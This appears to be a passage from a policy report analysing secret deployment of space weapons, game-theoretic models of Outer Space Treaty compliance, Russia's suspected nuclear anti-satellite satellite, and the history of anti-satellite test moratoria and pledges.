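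### Did the American announcement cause the Chinese test?

The United States announced its weapons in mid-September, and China tested a weapon about six weeks later. The reporter who questioned Jiang Bin mentioned that some analysts had connected the two events.

But Shiyan-33 had been in orbit for more than five months by the time Meink spoke, and China must have started work on it years earlier, so the announcement cannot have caused China to build or launch it. At most it could have affected when China ran the test or how hard it tried to hide the test. Preparing a missile and a satellite for an interception probably takes longer than six weeks, though China could have had everything ready and been waiting for a good moment.

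It is also possible that Meink spoke partly because of Shiyan-33, if American intelligence had already worked out what it was. Trevithick and Altman suggest that the Chinese deployment may have played a part in the American decision, but say that nobody knows. Or neither country's action may have affected the other's, since both had been developing such weapons for years and had plenty of other reasons to go ahead.

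Shiyan-33 went up in March, but the United States has not said when it launched its own weapons, so it is not publicly known which state deployed first. The order matters because, in the repeated game described earlier, each state restrains itself until it sees the other deploy. Both states had weapons in orbit before either said so publicly, so outsiders cannot tell which one abandoned restraint, or whether either was restraining itself at all.

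### Which motives for silence do the cases support?

Of the possible reasons for secrecy, fear of countermeasures has the most direct support, though the evidence mainly concerns withholding details. In February 2026 Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who leads the Space Force's combat command, said of efforts to protect American satellites, "I won't provide specifics, because I want those protective measures to work." He added that he did not want to tell Beijing and Moscow what he had done. The September announcement also withheld specifics.

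This motive cannot explain why states stayed silent after a rival had found out. The United States had been tracking Soviet interceptor explosions by radar for 15 years when Andropov made his promise. Russia kept calling Kosmos 2543 an inspector after US Space Command had called it a weapon, and China would not discuss its test even after the Pentagon had confirmed one.

Those silences make more sense if they were meant for other audiences. All three governments publicly opposed weapons in space at the time. The Soviet Union was campaigning against American plans for missile defence in orbit when Andropov spoke, and Russia and China were promoting a draft treaty against weapons in space. An admission would have made them look hypocritical to the countries whose votes they wanted at the United Nations. The United States, which had rejected the draft treaty and so had less of a position to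 protect, was the one that spoke. These are only a handful of governments, but the pattern fits this motive.

Habit could also explain much of this evidence. The Soviet Union used the name "Kosmos" for almost anything it preferred not to describe. "Shiyan" means "experiment", and China has given the name to dozens of satellites with equally bland missions. An official who attached the usual phrase about the space environment to Shiyan-33 may not have been part of any plan to deceive. But habit doesn't explain the ground launch if Paparo is right that China used it as a mask, because somebody had to decide to do that.

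The evidence for surprise as a motive is mixed. A state relying on a surprise attack would not want to test its weapon in view of foreign radars, but without a test it could not be sure that the weapon worked. The Soviet Union solved that problem by firing its cannon from a station that was about to burn up. China seems to have been willing to let others detect its test so that it could get data, which suggests that it valued a working weapon more than a secret one. Paparo found the test both brazen and furtive, and it may have been both if China tried to hide it from the public and smaller countries but expected the United States to see it.

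The cannon may have been kept secret partly to hide its weakness. The crew would have had to turn the whole station to aim it, and announcing it would have invited ridicule as well as protest. However, nobody has produced a document showing that this was a motive.

There is little sign that secrecy delayed or prevented a rival's deployment, which was its advantage in the repeated game. China launched Shiyan-33 before the United States had acknowledged any weapons. Either the Chinese already knew about the American weapons, assumed they existed, or would have launched regardless.

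### The weapons nobody has counted

The record of weapons in orbit includes only those that somebody discovered or admitted. There is no way to tell how many others there are, which affects the conclusions in several ways.

Most of the discoveries happened because a weapon did something that radar could see. The Soviet interceptors exploded, Kosmos 2543 released a fast object, and Shiyan-33 reportedly fired one. A jammer can spend its whole life in orbit without transmitting, which makes it harder to discover. If states had put ten weapons that fire projectiles and ten jammers in orbit, and outsiders discovered eight of the first kind but only one of the second, the public would conclude that almost nine in ten orbital weapons fire projectiles, when only half do.

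The record also undercounts recent weapons, because secrets take time to come out. If each secret weapon has a 10% chance of coming to light every year, the public will have heard of 27% of those launched three years ago and more than 99% of those launched 50 years ago. So a list with several Soviet cases and only a few recent ones would not show that secret deployment has become rarer. A run of new cases in 2026 would not show that it has become more common either, because more companies now watch satellites with radars and cameras and find things that would have gone unnoticed in 1974.

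The record also depends heavily on the United States, whose radars, officials and newspapers supplied most of what the world knows about Russian and Chinese weapons. The public American catalogue gives the orbits of Russian and Chinese military satellites but omits those of many secret American ones, though amateur astronomers fill some of the gaps. The public learned about American weapons in orbit from an American official, but about the Chinese test from China's main rival. A list built from these sources will tend to make the United States look more open than it is.

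This selection also affects which motives appear in the record. If a state hides a weapon to prevent countermeasures, it succeeds only when its rivals never find out, so the successful cases go unrecorded. A state that stays silent to avoid embarrassment may still be found out by its rivals, and the case can then enter the record. The known cases are therefore biased towards embarrassment as a motive over preventing countermeasures, whatever the true balance. The Salyut-3 cannon is the best evidence that other cases may be missing, since it flew on a publicly known station and stayed secret for many years after the station was gone.

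Some objects that look like weapons may not be weapons, and their owners may have described them truthfully. China's spaceplane could be a test vehicle, and the fast object of 2017 could have been an experiment with no military use. Counting every suspicious release as a weapon would inflate the total and make states look more deceptive than they are.

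## Does the Outer Space Treaty deter deployment, and when would a state break it?

The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but allows most conventional ones. States have put conventional weapons there, often without announcing it, but in almost 60 years no state has been confirmed to have put a nuclear one there. This would be strong evidence that the treaty works if several states had badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit and outsiders could be confident of recognising one.

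### How a treaty without enforcement can restrain

No authority can force a state to keep the treaty. The UN Security Council could condemn a breach, but as Cotterell points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (2026), Russia could veto the resolution. The United States and China could also veto resolutions against them.

The treaty can still influence a government that cares how others will react. Its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is fairly clear, because a warhead is either in orbit or on the ground, whereas governments can argue for years about whether a satellite with a grappling arm is a weapon. When a state breaks a clear rule, other states can more easily agree that it has done something wrong and punish it.

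A state that breaks the treaty bears the breach cost, which may include the loss of its reputation for keeping promises, its allies' support and its rivals' restraint. Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would probably anger friendly states as well as rivals, because an explosion would damage satellites regardless of who owned them. China has many satellites, so Russia would have to consider China's reaction as well as that of the United States.

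The treaty also gives each government reason to expect restraint from the others, because all of them made the same promise and would lose something by breaking it. In an assurance game, that expectation may be enough to keep a state from deploying.

Over time, compliance can become a norm that states expect one another to follow. Officials who have worked under a ban for decades may never seriously consider breaking it, and anyone who proposes doing so has to explain why their country should be the first. Even governments accused of planning a breach seem to feel this pressure. In November 2026 the Russian embassy in Berlin responded to such an accusation by insisting that Russia "strictly adheres" to the treaty. A government that expected no consequences from a breach would have had little reason to issue that denial, though the denial does not show what Russia is building.

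### The breach cost in numbers

Suppose the two states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma sign a treaty against deployment, and the first to breach it loses 2.5 from its payoff. A state that deploys in response to a breach loses only 0.5, because others blame it less and international law sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty that another state has seriously violated.

| | Without a breach cost | With a breach cost |
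|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Deploy first, with no answer | 5 | 2.5 |
| Answer the other's deployment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restrain while the other deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 for continued restraint. If the rival then deploys too, the state that went first gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Deploying in response is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 for doing nothing. Each state now does best by matching the other, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

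This works only if the penalty for deploying first is above 2, the difference in payoff between deploying alone and mutual restraint. The penalty for responding must also stay below 1. If it were higher, the victim of a breach would do better to accept it, and no state would need to fear retaliation.

Even then, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more likely than not to restrain itself too. If p is the probability that it does, restraint is worth 3p and deployment is worth 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 2p, so restraint is better only when p is above 0.5. A state that thinks its rival has probably cheated already will deploy despite the treaty, and will see itself as answering a breach even if it is the first to break the treaty.

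These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how much Russia or the United States would lose by breaking the treaty.

### Secret breaches and the last resort

Now suppose that a state loses 2.5 for breaching the treaty only if others discover the deployment, which happens with probability q. Deploying alone is then worth 5 − 2.5q on average, so the treaty deters it only if q is above 0.8. If q is 0.5, secret deployment is worth 3.75, which is more than the 3 the state gets from mutual restraint.

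That is a much higher requirement than the 0.11 per period in the repeated game, where discovery also ended the rival's restraint for good. If c is a single breach cost paid on discovery, the condition in that game becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / {δ[R − P + c(1 − δ)]}

When δ = 0.9, a penalty of c = 2.5 lowers the minimum q only from 0.11 to 0.10. The penalty may add little to the fear of retaliation between rivals who expect to face each other for many years. The treaty may be more useful for establishing what counts as cheating.

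A state that finds a rival's warhead in orbit must also convince other governments that it is there. It may be unable to prove this without exposing its sensors or spies, and other governments may suspect that the accusation is politically motivated. If the state has a 90% chance of finding the weapon and then a 60% chance of persuading others, the rival faces the penalty for breaching the treaty only 54% of the time, well short of the 80% needed to deter deployment in a single round.

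Fear of defeat can make even an open breach worthwhile. Suppose a government expects to lose a war unless it can disable its enemy's satellites, so that deploying alone is worth 9 to it instead of 5. Subtracting the breach cost leaves 6.5, more than twice the value of restraint. Better surveillance would not deter this government, because it would deploy even if it were certain that everyone would find out. Only a breach cost above 6 would prevent deployment in this "last resort" case.

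A state can also reach this point because it has little left to lose. A government already under heavy sanctions and with few allies might lose 1.5 from a breach instead of 2.5, and an open breach would then be worth more than restraint with the original payoffs. The table compares these cases, with restraint worth 3 in all of them.

| | Open breach | Secret breach, q = 0.5 | Discovery chance needed to deter |
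|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 | 3.75 | Above 0.8 |
| Isolated state (breach cost of 1.5) | 3.5 | 4.25 | No chance is high enough |
| Fear of defeat (deploying alone worth 9) | 6.5 | 7.75 | No chance is high enough |

### The Soviet bomb that would not complete an orbit

The first test of the treaty came within a month of its entry into force. On 3 November 1967 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls on its target without entering orbit. According to *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (McNamara, 1967), a FOBS would put its warhead into orbit at about 160 kilometres, then fire an engine to slow it down and drop it on the target, generally before it had completed one orbit.

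Some of these low paths would avoid American early-warning radars. Nobody could work out the target until the engine fired, about three minutes before impact. McNamara thought the most likely targets were the roughly 40 American bomber bases, since bombers can escape if they have time to take off. But the weapon would be much less accurate than an ordinary missile and carry a smaller warhead. New American radars would also soon restore about 15 minutes of warning.

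Whether the tests broke the treaty depended partly on what it means to "place in orbit" a nuclear weapon. According to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*, McNamara consulted Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, and concluded that the tests did not break it. There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried warheads, and the treaty did not ban testing a vehicle that could carry one. McNamara also argued that the drafters had wanted to stop states from keeping nuclear weapons overhead as a threat in peacetime, but had not meant to cover weapons that a state would launch only in war.

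Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, disagreed. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go round the Earth, even if its owner brings it down early. Welsh was right about the physics, but his argument mattered only for a FOBS with a warhead aboard, because tests without one were lawful on either reading.

McNamara also had political reasons for caution. He warned that "vague charges" of a breach would make the treaty look like a tool for scoring political points. According to The Space Review, his reading also gave legal cover to American weapons, including a planned missile defence that would explode nuclear warheads about 560 kilometres up. Protecting that system may have been a motive, but its warheads would not have entered orbit, so even Welsh's reading would probably have allowed them.

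The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1968 and insisted that the weapon would not make a complete orbit. This is weak evidence that the treaty shaped the weapon, because Soviet work on the system began in 1962, five years before the treaty. Time reported that Washington had tracked eleven test launches since September 1966, four months before the treaty opened for signature.

The short flight also made military sense. When a reporter asked whether the Soviet Union might leave the weapon circling the Earth, McNamara said there was "no advantage to it". Leaving it there would expose the weapon to attack, give the United States more warning and violate the treaty. The first two reasons would have applied without the treaty. The case therefore shows that Moscow wanted to be able to say it was complying, but not that the treaty changed the weapon.

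It also shows that the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is less clear than it looks. The Space Review argues that even a warhead that circled the Earth several times would fall outside the ban if its owner launched it only at the start of a war. That is hard to reconcile with McNamara's answer to the reporter. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, noted that the Soviet rocket could clearly fly several orbits, and that Washington had not worked out what it would do if one did so without any evidence of a warhead. The two superpowers eventually banned fractional systems separately, in the SALT II treaty of 1979.

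American commanders never planned to rely on the treaty alone. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 1967 that the United States had to be able to deal with nuclear weapons in orbit "with or without a treaty", as quoted in *The Orbital Bombing System*. Preparing to do so can support a ban, because a state gains less by cheating if its rival can quickly destroy the weapon.

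### Russia's suspected nuclear weapon

In February 2024 the White House confirmed reports that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites. The intelligence led American officials to ask whether Russia was preparing to abandon the Outer Space Treaty, according to *US intelligence points to advances in Russia's nuclear capabilities* by Barnes, Demirjian and colleagues. Officials also pointed to Kosmos 2553, a Russian satellite whose purpose governments still dispute.

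According to Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, the United States eventually said that Kosmos 2553 carried nothing nuclear (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). If so, the satellite was lawful for the same reason as the Soviet tests of 1967, even if Russia was using it to prepare a nuclear weapon. Article IV does not forbid a state from flying the carrier without the warhead.

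In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and Russia vetoed the resolution. The veto looked suspicious because Russia had already accepted the ban in the Outer Space Treaty. Russia said the resolution should have covered all weapons in space, not just weapons of mass destruction, which matched its long-standing proposals. The veto is therefore weak evidence of a plan to break the treaty, although voting for the resolution would have been an easy way for Russia to reassure others.

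Warnings became more frequent in 2026. In April, the head of US Space Command said he was "very concerned" that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, though he cited unconfirmed reports (Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon*, 2026). In October, the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated its view that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and said the weapon could suddenly disable or degrade "thousands of satellites" (David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026). The agency added that it had only recently been able to assess Russia's progress more precisely (Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments*).

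In November three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence agencies thought Russia might launch the weapon as early as December. They called the satellite Sputnik-S and said Russia had assembled it several years ago and stored it near Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026) reports warnings shared within NATO that month that the satellite could be in orbit within 60 days, a period that runs into January 2027. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as a suspected operational version of Kosmos 2553 and notes that the claim of an imminent launch was new.

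The Kremlin's spokesman said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously. The German government took the threat very seriously but warned against "excessive nervousness" (Märkische Oderzeitung's *Atomwaffe im All?*, 2026). Podvig calls the evidence of a nuclear plan "extremely thin".

American intelligence agencies have judged for more than two years that Russia is working on such a weapon, and they are probably right. The claim that a launch is close is much less certain. It comes from anonymous accounts of intelligence that NATO members share with one another, so several agencies may agree without each having its own evidence.

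If Sputnik-S has been in storage for years, Russia may have held back because it feared the consequences of breaking the treaty. The American disclosure in 2024 may have increased that fear by making it harder to launch the satellite unnoticed. But Podvig mentions reports that Sputnik-S was delayed, which might only mean technical trouble. Russia may also have planned to keep it in reserve for a war. Building and storing the satellite breaks no rule, so a state can be within weeks of a breach and still comply with the treaty.

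Russia's suspected motives are close to the last-resort case. Pentagon officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2024 that Russia was developing the weapon because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Russia has long included destroying American satellites in its plans for nuclear war, and sees anti-satellite weapons as a way to keep its nuclear deterrent credible. Participants in the GCSP meeting on verification suggested two more recent motives, the growth of very large satellite constellations and American plans for interceptors in orbit.

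A government would break the treaty as a last resort only if it believed that defeat was near and that a nuclear weapon in orbit could prevent it. Military weakness alone is not enough, since NATO's conventional forces have been stronger than Russia's for decades and Russia apparently has not put a nuclear weapon in orbit in that time.

Russia has openly stopped complying with a lesser space treaty, the Registration Convention. It has told the United Nations that it will no longer report its military satellites, which the convention requires it to do (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Even the Soviet Union had registered its spy satellites. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese site, Russia justified the change with a domestic law that took effect in July 2025. The first satellite it left out was Kosmos 2600, launched in February 2026, and Russia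 announced the policy in a filing at the end of August. The public learned of it only when the astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed the change on 1 December (Lausson, 2026, *La Russie cesse de déclarer ses satellites militaires à l’ONU*).

Russia used to register every military satellite and now registers none. It committed this breach openly and not as a last resort, and it seems to have faced few consequences so far. Russia wouldn't necessarily treat the nuclear ban the same way, because failing to register a satellite doesn't damage anyone else's, and other states would react far more strongly to a warhead. But the change does make a secret launch slightly easier, because leaving one satellite off the register no longer attracts attention when all the others are missing too.

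### Would states want nuclear weapons in orbit anyway?

States may have obeyed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because they never much wanted to put them there. If deploying alone were worth only 2.5 without a treaty, restraint would be the better choice anyway, and we could learn nothing from decades of compliance about how much breaking the treaty would reduce a state's payoff. The Space Review takes roughly this view, calling nuclear weapons based on satellites "undesirable, expensive, and impractical".

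By 1967 the United States had already studied a FOBS and decided not to build one, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A warhead kept in orbit is exposed to attack, hard to maintain, and over its target only some of the time. It also isn't needed to destroy satellites. In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States launched a nuclear weapon from the ground and exploded it about 400 kilometres up. According to Cotterell, the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit then or went up in the following weeks. Podvig says that keeping a weapon in orbit is "not the best way" to cause such an explosion.

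The damage would also be hard to confine to an enemy. Cole describes a simulation in which a one-megaton explosion about 480 kilometres above the South Atlantic disabled roughly 98% of the modelled satellites within a week. Analysts told PBS News that the danger to Russia's own satellites might stop Moscow from using a different suspected Russian weapon, aimed at Starlink.

Yet military usefulness is partly a matter of opinion. The Pentagon thought a FOBS had more drawbacks than benefits, but the Soviet Union deployed one anyway. White House staff asked why, which led to the memorandum *Military Significance of Soviet FOBS* (1967). Participants in the GCSP meeting noted that an orbital weapon would give less warning than one on the ground and might let its owner strike first, though it would also tempt the owner to use it before someone destroyed it.

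The explanation probably fits the Cold War better than today. In 1962 there were about two dozen satellites to damage, and a missile could destroy an important one. Disabling a constellation of thousands now would take many conventional weapons or one nuclear explosion. The temptation to put a nuclear weapon in orbit is therefore likely to be growing, at least for states with few satellites of their own. The same GCSP participants suggested reducing it by making satellites more resistant to radiation, moving constellations to higher orbits and preparing to replace losses quickly. These measures would work whether states comply because they fear the consequences of a breach or because the weapon is of little use.

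The two explanations can both be true. Modest consequences for breaking the treaty are enough to deter a state that would gain little by cheating. Low military value may have made the ban possible in 1967, and the habit of keeping it may since have made the consequences of being the first to break it more serious. But nobody can say how much restraint the treaty adds until some government clearly wants a nuclear weapon in orbit and still holds back.

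### Does the ban push competition into permitted weapons?

Another objection is that the treaty has only shifted the arms race from orbital warheads to weapons it still allows in orbit, such as jammers, interceptors and satellites that ram others. According to the U.S. Space Force, Russia launched probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and placed the last four in orbits matching those of American national security satellites. The United States has acknowledged weapons of its own, and China has reportedly tested one. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) say the treaty needs updating.

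A small change to the example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state can also deploy a conventional weapon, which does not breach the treaty and is worth 4 if its rival has none. Without a treaty, the state would choose the nuclear weapon, worth 5, over restraint, worth 3. With the treaty, the nuclear weapon is worth only 2.5 if others see it, so the state chooses the conventional weapon, which is still worth more than restraint.

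But the permitted weapon also makes the nuclear ban easier to keep. Cheating would now gain the state only 1 more than it could get lawfully, whereas in the original example it gained 2 more than restraint. A chance of discovery above 0.4 would therefore deter a secret nuclear deployment, instead of one above 0.8. A wider treaty that banned both kinds of weapon might make the nuclear ban harder to keep, unless it also improved detection or increased what a state loses when its breach is discovered.

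The treaty also probably didn't cause the conventional competition. Jammers and small interceptors can attack one satellite without disabling everyone's, so armed forces would have wanted them anyway. The Soviet Union made its first successful interceptions in orbit a year after the treaty, but it must have started developing the interceptors well before. And if some states did switch from nuclear weapons to jammers, the change was an improvement, since a jammer does no lasting harm to other countries' satellites. The objection is more convincing as a warning against treating the treaty as a general ban on weapons in orbit, because a government can comply with it fully and still take part in the competition that the prisoner's dilemma describes.

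### Leaving the treaty instead of breaking it

A state can lawfully leave the treaty by giving a year's notice, but it remains bound during that year, and its rivals can use the time to prepare. By contrast, a state that secretly breaks the treaty gains most while its rivals still trust the treaty and hold back.

If a rival needs three years to build its own weapon, a state that withdraws from the treaty would have the only one for at most two years, because the rival can start building during the one-year wait before withdrawal takes effect. A state that cheats would have the full three years after discovery, plus however long the weapon stays hidden. If the rival could respond within a year, withdrawal would give no head start, and the state would get a payoff of 1 for mutual deployment instead of keeping the 3 for mutual restraint. Withdrawal would then make sense only for a state that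 prefers mutual deployment or thinks its rival won't respond.

Withdrawal damages trust less than a secret breach does, because the treaty allows it and other governments know the state is no longer bound. When a secret breach is discovered, they have to wonder how long it went on and who else might be cheating. Lawful withdrawal still has political consequences. The United States gave the required notice in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Raju notes that China and Russia have been especially wary of American missile defences since then. A state cannot withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty's nuclear rule alone, so by leaving it would also give up its claim to the treaty's benefits.

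A government in the last-resort case is unlikely to withdraw from the treaty first, because it cannot wait out the one-year notice period if it expects to lose a war in months. The reported plan for Sputnik-S also leaves too little time for a lawful withdrawal. Even if Russia had given notice on the day the German reports appeared, the treaty would bind it until November 2027, so launching a nuclear weapon by January 2027 would be a breach.

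Russia's recent behaviour suggests that it may not think it needs to withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty. The Registration Convention also allows a party to leave on a year's notice, but Russia stopped reporting its military satellites without leaving.

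## Which limits on space weapons have states kept, and why those?

Russia stopped reporting its military satellites, apparently with few consequences, but other limits on military activity in space have lasted for decades. Some restrict what a state may have, such as a nuclear warhead in orbit, while others restrict what it may do, such as destroying a satellite. Diplomats have argued for years about which kind to negotiate. The record suggests that the kind of limit matters less than whether rivals can see a breach, what states give up by complying, and who gains.

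### Limits that lasted and one that never began

| Limit | Can rivals see a breach? | What does compliance cost? | Who gains? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (since 1967) | A large force, probably; a single warhead, perhaps not | Little in the Cold War, perhaps more now | Everyone with satellites | No confirmed breach |
| No missile interceptors in orbit (1972–2002) | Yes, for a large constellation | Little while the technology was immature | Both superpowers, whose missiles could still get through | Kept until the United States withdrew |
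| No destroying other states' satellites (unwritten) | Yes | Little in peace, a lot in war | Everyone, but heavy users most | Kept |
| No destructive missile tests against satellites (pledge of 2022) | Yes | Little | Everyone with satellites in low orbit | Kept, but three of the four states that have tested did not join |
| No weapons of any kind in orbit (draft treaty of 2008) | Often not | A lot for a state that wants interceptors | States whose weapons are on the ground | Never adopted |

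States will sometimes accept limits on possessing weapons, as they did when they banned nuclear weapons and interceptors in orbit. They gave up little at the time. Bombs in orbit had little military appeal in 1967, and nobody could have built an effective shield of orbiting interceptors in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned them. The United States left that treaty once it wanted missile defences more than it valued the limits, although the defences it then built were on the ground.

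In *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, Gallagher and Sankaran trace the unwritten rule against destroying other countries' satellites to the Cold War and find that no state has ever broken it. The rule has not yet faced its hardest test, a major war between two states that have already shot down satellites of their own. The physicist Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, argued in 1985 that making satellites safe from attack is paradoxical, because armed forces will then use them for more threatening jobs, such as finding targets, and their enemies will want weapons to stop them. The Space Force now gives much the same reason for its weapons in orbit, saying they defend against "space-enabled attacks".

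### Four destroyed satellites

Since 2007, four states have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from the Earth's surface. The figures below are approximate counts of the fragments that trackers catalogued.

| Test | Target | Altitude | Tracked fragments | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | 860 km | 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
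| United States, February 2008 | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | 250 km | 175 | All fell within two years |
| India, March 2019 | Microsat-R, a satellite launched as a target | 280 km | 130 | All fell within a few years |
| Russia, November 2021 | Kosmos 1408, a dead spy satellite | 480 km | 1,800 | Most have fallen |

Air resistance explains most of the difference. At 250 kilometres it brings most fragments down within weeks or months, but at 860 kilometres they can stay up for decades. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, written a few years ago, counted more than 3,400 fragments still in orbit from all destructive tests. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report counted 2,773.

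Debris makes it almost impossible to test an anti-satellite missile against a target in secret. Each fragment leaves the collision at a slightly different speed and enters its own orbit, but all these orbits pass close to the point of impact. Anyone with good radar data can trace the orbits back to find where and when they crossed, then identify the state responsible from a missile launch that fits that time and place. In the repeated game, the probability q of detecting such a test is close to 1.

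The same physics prevents a tester from aiming its debris at rivals. The fragments spread out along the orbit within days, and over the following months their orbits rotate around the Earth at different rates until the debris surrounds the planet. The tester's satellites then have to fly through the debris too. After the Russian test, seven people on the International Space Station, including Russians, sheltered in their capsules. Even India's low-altitude test threw debris across the station's path, according to an open letter that Loverro and colleagues quote.

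A state also loses little by giving up destructive tests, since it can still practise with near misses and missile defence tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defence interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need the same motors, guidance and control systems. Hitting a satellite can even be easier than hitting a missile, because a satellite follows a predictable path and doesn't release decoys, as a modern missile might. As a rule of thumb, a missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites.

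### The American pledge and those who refused it

In April 2022 US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By the Stimson Center's count, 34 more countries made the same pledge, including Canada, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, though none of the 34 had ever carried out such a test.

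Some states argued at the UN in July 2026 that a test ban was too narrow, because it left out the development, deployment and use of anti-satellite missiles, as well as weapons based in space. The overlap with missile defence is another obstacle, since governments may suspect that limits on anti-satellite missiles will lead to limits on their defences. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the two can be separated, because a state can develop either anti-satellite missiles or missile defences without creating debris.

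Loverro and colleagues hoped that if the United States alone declared a moratorium, its rivals would follow. Their precedent was the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1991, which the US Congress answered with a temporary ban a year later. Negotiators completed a treaty against nuclear tests in 1996, and its signatories, including the United States, have mostly kept to it, although it never came into force. In more than four years, the anti-satellite pledge has not led China, Russia or India to follow.

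Nobody has carried out a destructive missile test against a satellite since 2021, but the pledge may not be the reason. There were four such tests in the 15 years to November 2021. If tests came at random at that rate, there would be about a 26% chance of none in the next five years. The true rate was probably lower, because the 15-year period begins and ends with a test, and a lower rate would make a five-year gap more likely. China had also stopped tests that create debris long before the pledge.

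The pledge still stood in October 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, but any president could drop it. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions supporting the December 2022 UN vote, but the resolutions lapsed without becoming law. The current administration has kept the pledge and done little to promote it. In July 2026 the United States gave the UN seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge. In 2025 a Pentagon official told Congress that the United States should avoid "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards", though the official wasn't discussing a law against tests.

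A state that made the pledge could also evade it by calling the destruction of a satellite a safety measure. When the United States destroyed its satellite USA-193 in 2008, it said it was protecting people on the ground from the toxic fuel on board. A UN agenda item, quoted at the top of a statement by Iran's representative (Sayyadnejad, 2026), covers the intentional destruction of spacecraft "determined to be necessary", but someone would have to decide what was necessary.

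The pledge does not cover the newest weapons either. If the reports about Shiyan-33 are right, China fired a weapon already in orbit at a missile that was not in orbit. The American pledge would allow such a test, and it would also allow the United States to test Golden Dome's interceptors against missiles.

### Test pauses in the Cold War

The superpowers' first attempt at restraint was informal, and each side misunderstood the other. In 1970 the United States put on standby the nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles it kept on Johnston Island, in the Pacific. Some officials hoped the Soviet Union would show restraint in return, and when it stopped testing orbital interceptors in 1971, they thought it had. But a Soviet military appraisal from 1972 still listed the Johnston Island missiles as active, along with another programme that the United States had cancelled. Gallagher and Sankaran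 conclude that the Soviet tests, which resumed in 1976, probably stopped for some other reason. States need to be able to see compliance as well as breaches, because they can't reward restraint they haven't noticed.

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space and declared a moratorium on testing them. A mutual halt would have preserved the Soviet lead, because the Soviet Union had already tested its interceptor many times, while the United States had yet to fire its new air-launched missile at a satellite.

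The United States did not accept. On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fighter launched the missile and destroyed Solwind, an American scientific satellite, leaving almost 300 tracked fragments. Moscow had warned that such a test would release it from its promise, but it did not resume its own tests.

In December 1985 Congress did what the Reagan administration would not and barred further tests of the missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held off. Like the strategies of the repeated game, the ban made one side's restraint depend on the other's. According to the Lowy Institute, Reagan threatened the following year to veto a bill that kept the ban. Congress kept it anyway, and it lapsed only after the Air Force gave up the missile in 1988, partly because it could not complete the tests.

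The Soviet moratorium had no clear end. The Soviet Union dissolved without carrying out another destructive test, and Russia did not destroy a satellite until 2021.

Both countries could easily see whether the other was keeping to the pause, and the Soviet Union had good reason to believe Congress because American law is public. But the law applied only to the anti-satellite programme, so it did not cover the Delta 180 experiment of September 1986, which the United States ran as missile defence research. Two American spacecraft collided in that experiment, which taught engineers a good deal about hitting objects in orbit without breaking any rule.

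### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 and revised the draft in 2014. It would bar its parties from placing weapons in space and from using or threatening force against objects there. It defines a weapon as any space object produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects, or to harm people or things on Earth.

The United States calls the draft "fundamentally flawed", according to Raju. It objects that the draft does not adequately define a weapon in space, covers only some of the threats to satellites, and has no strong system for verifying compliance. The omission of ground-based missiles matters most to Washington. China could keep those missiles while the United States gave up its orbital interceptors.

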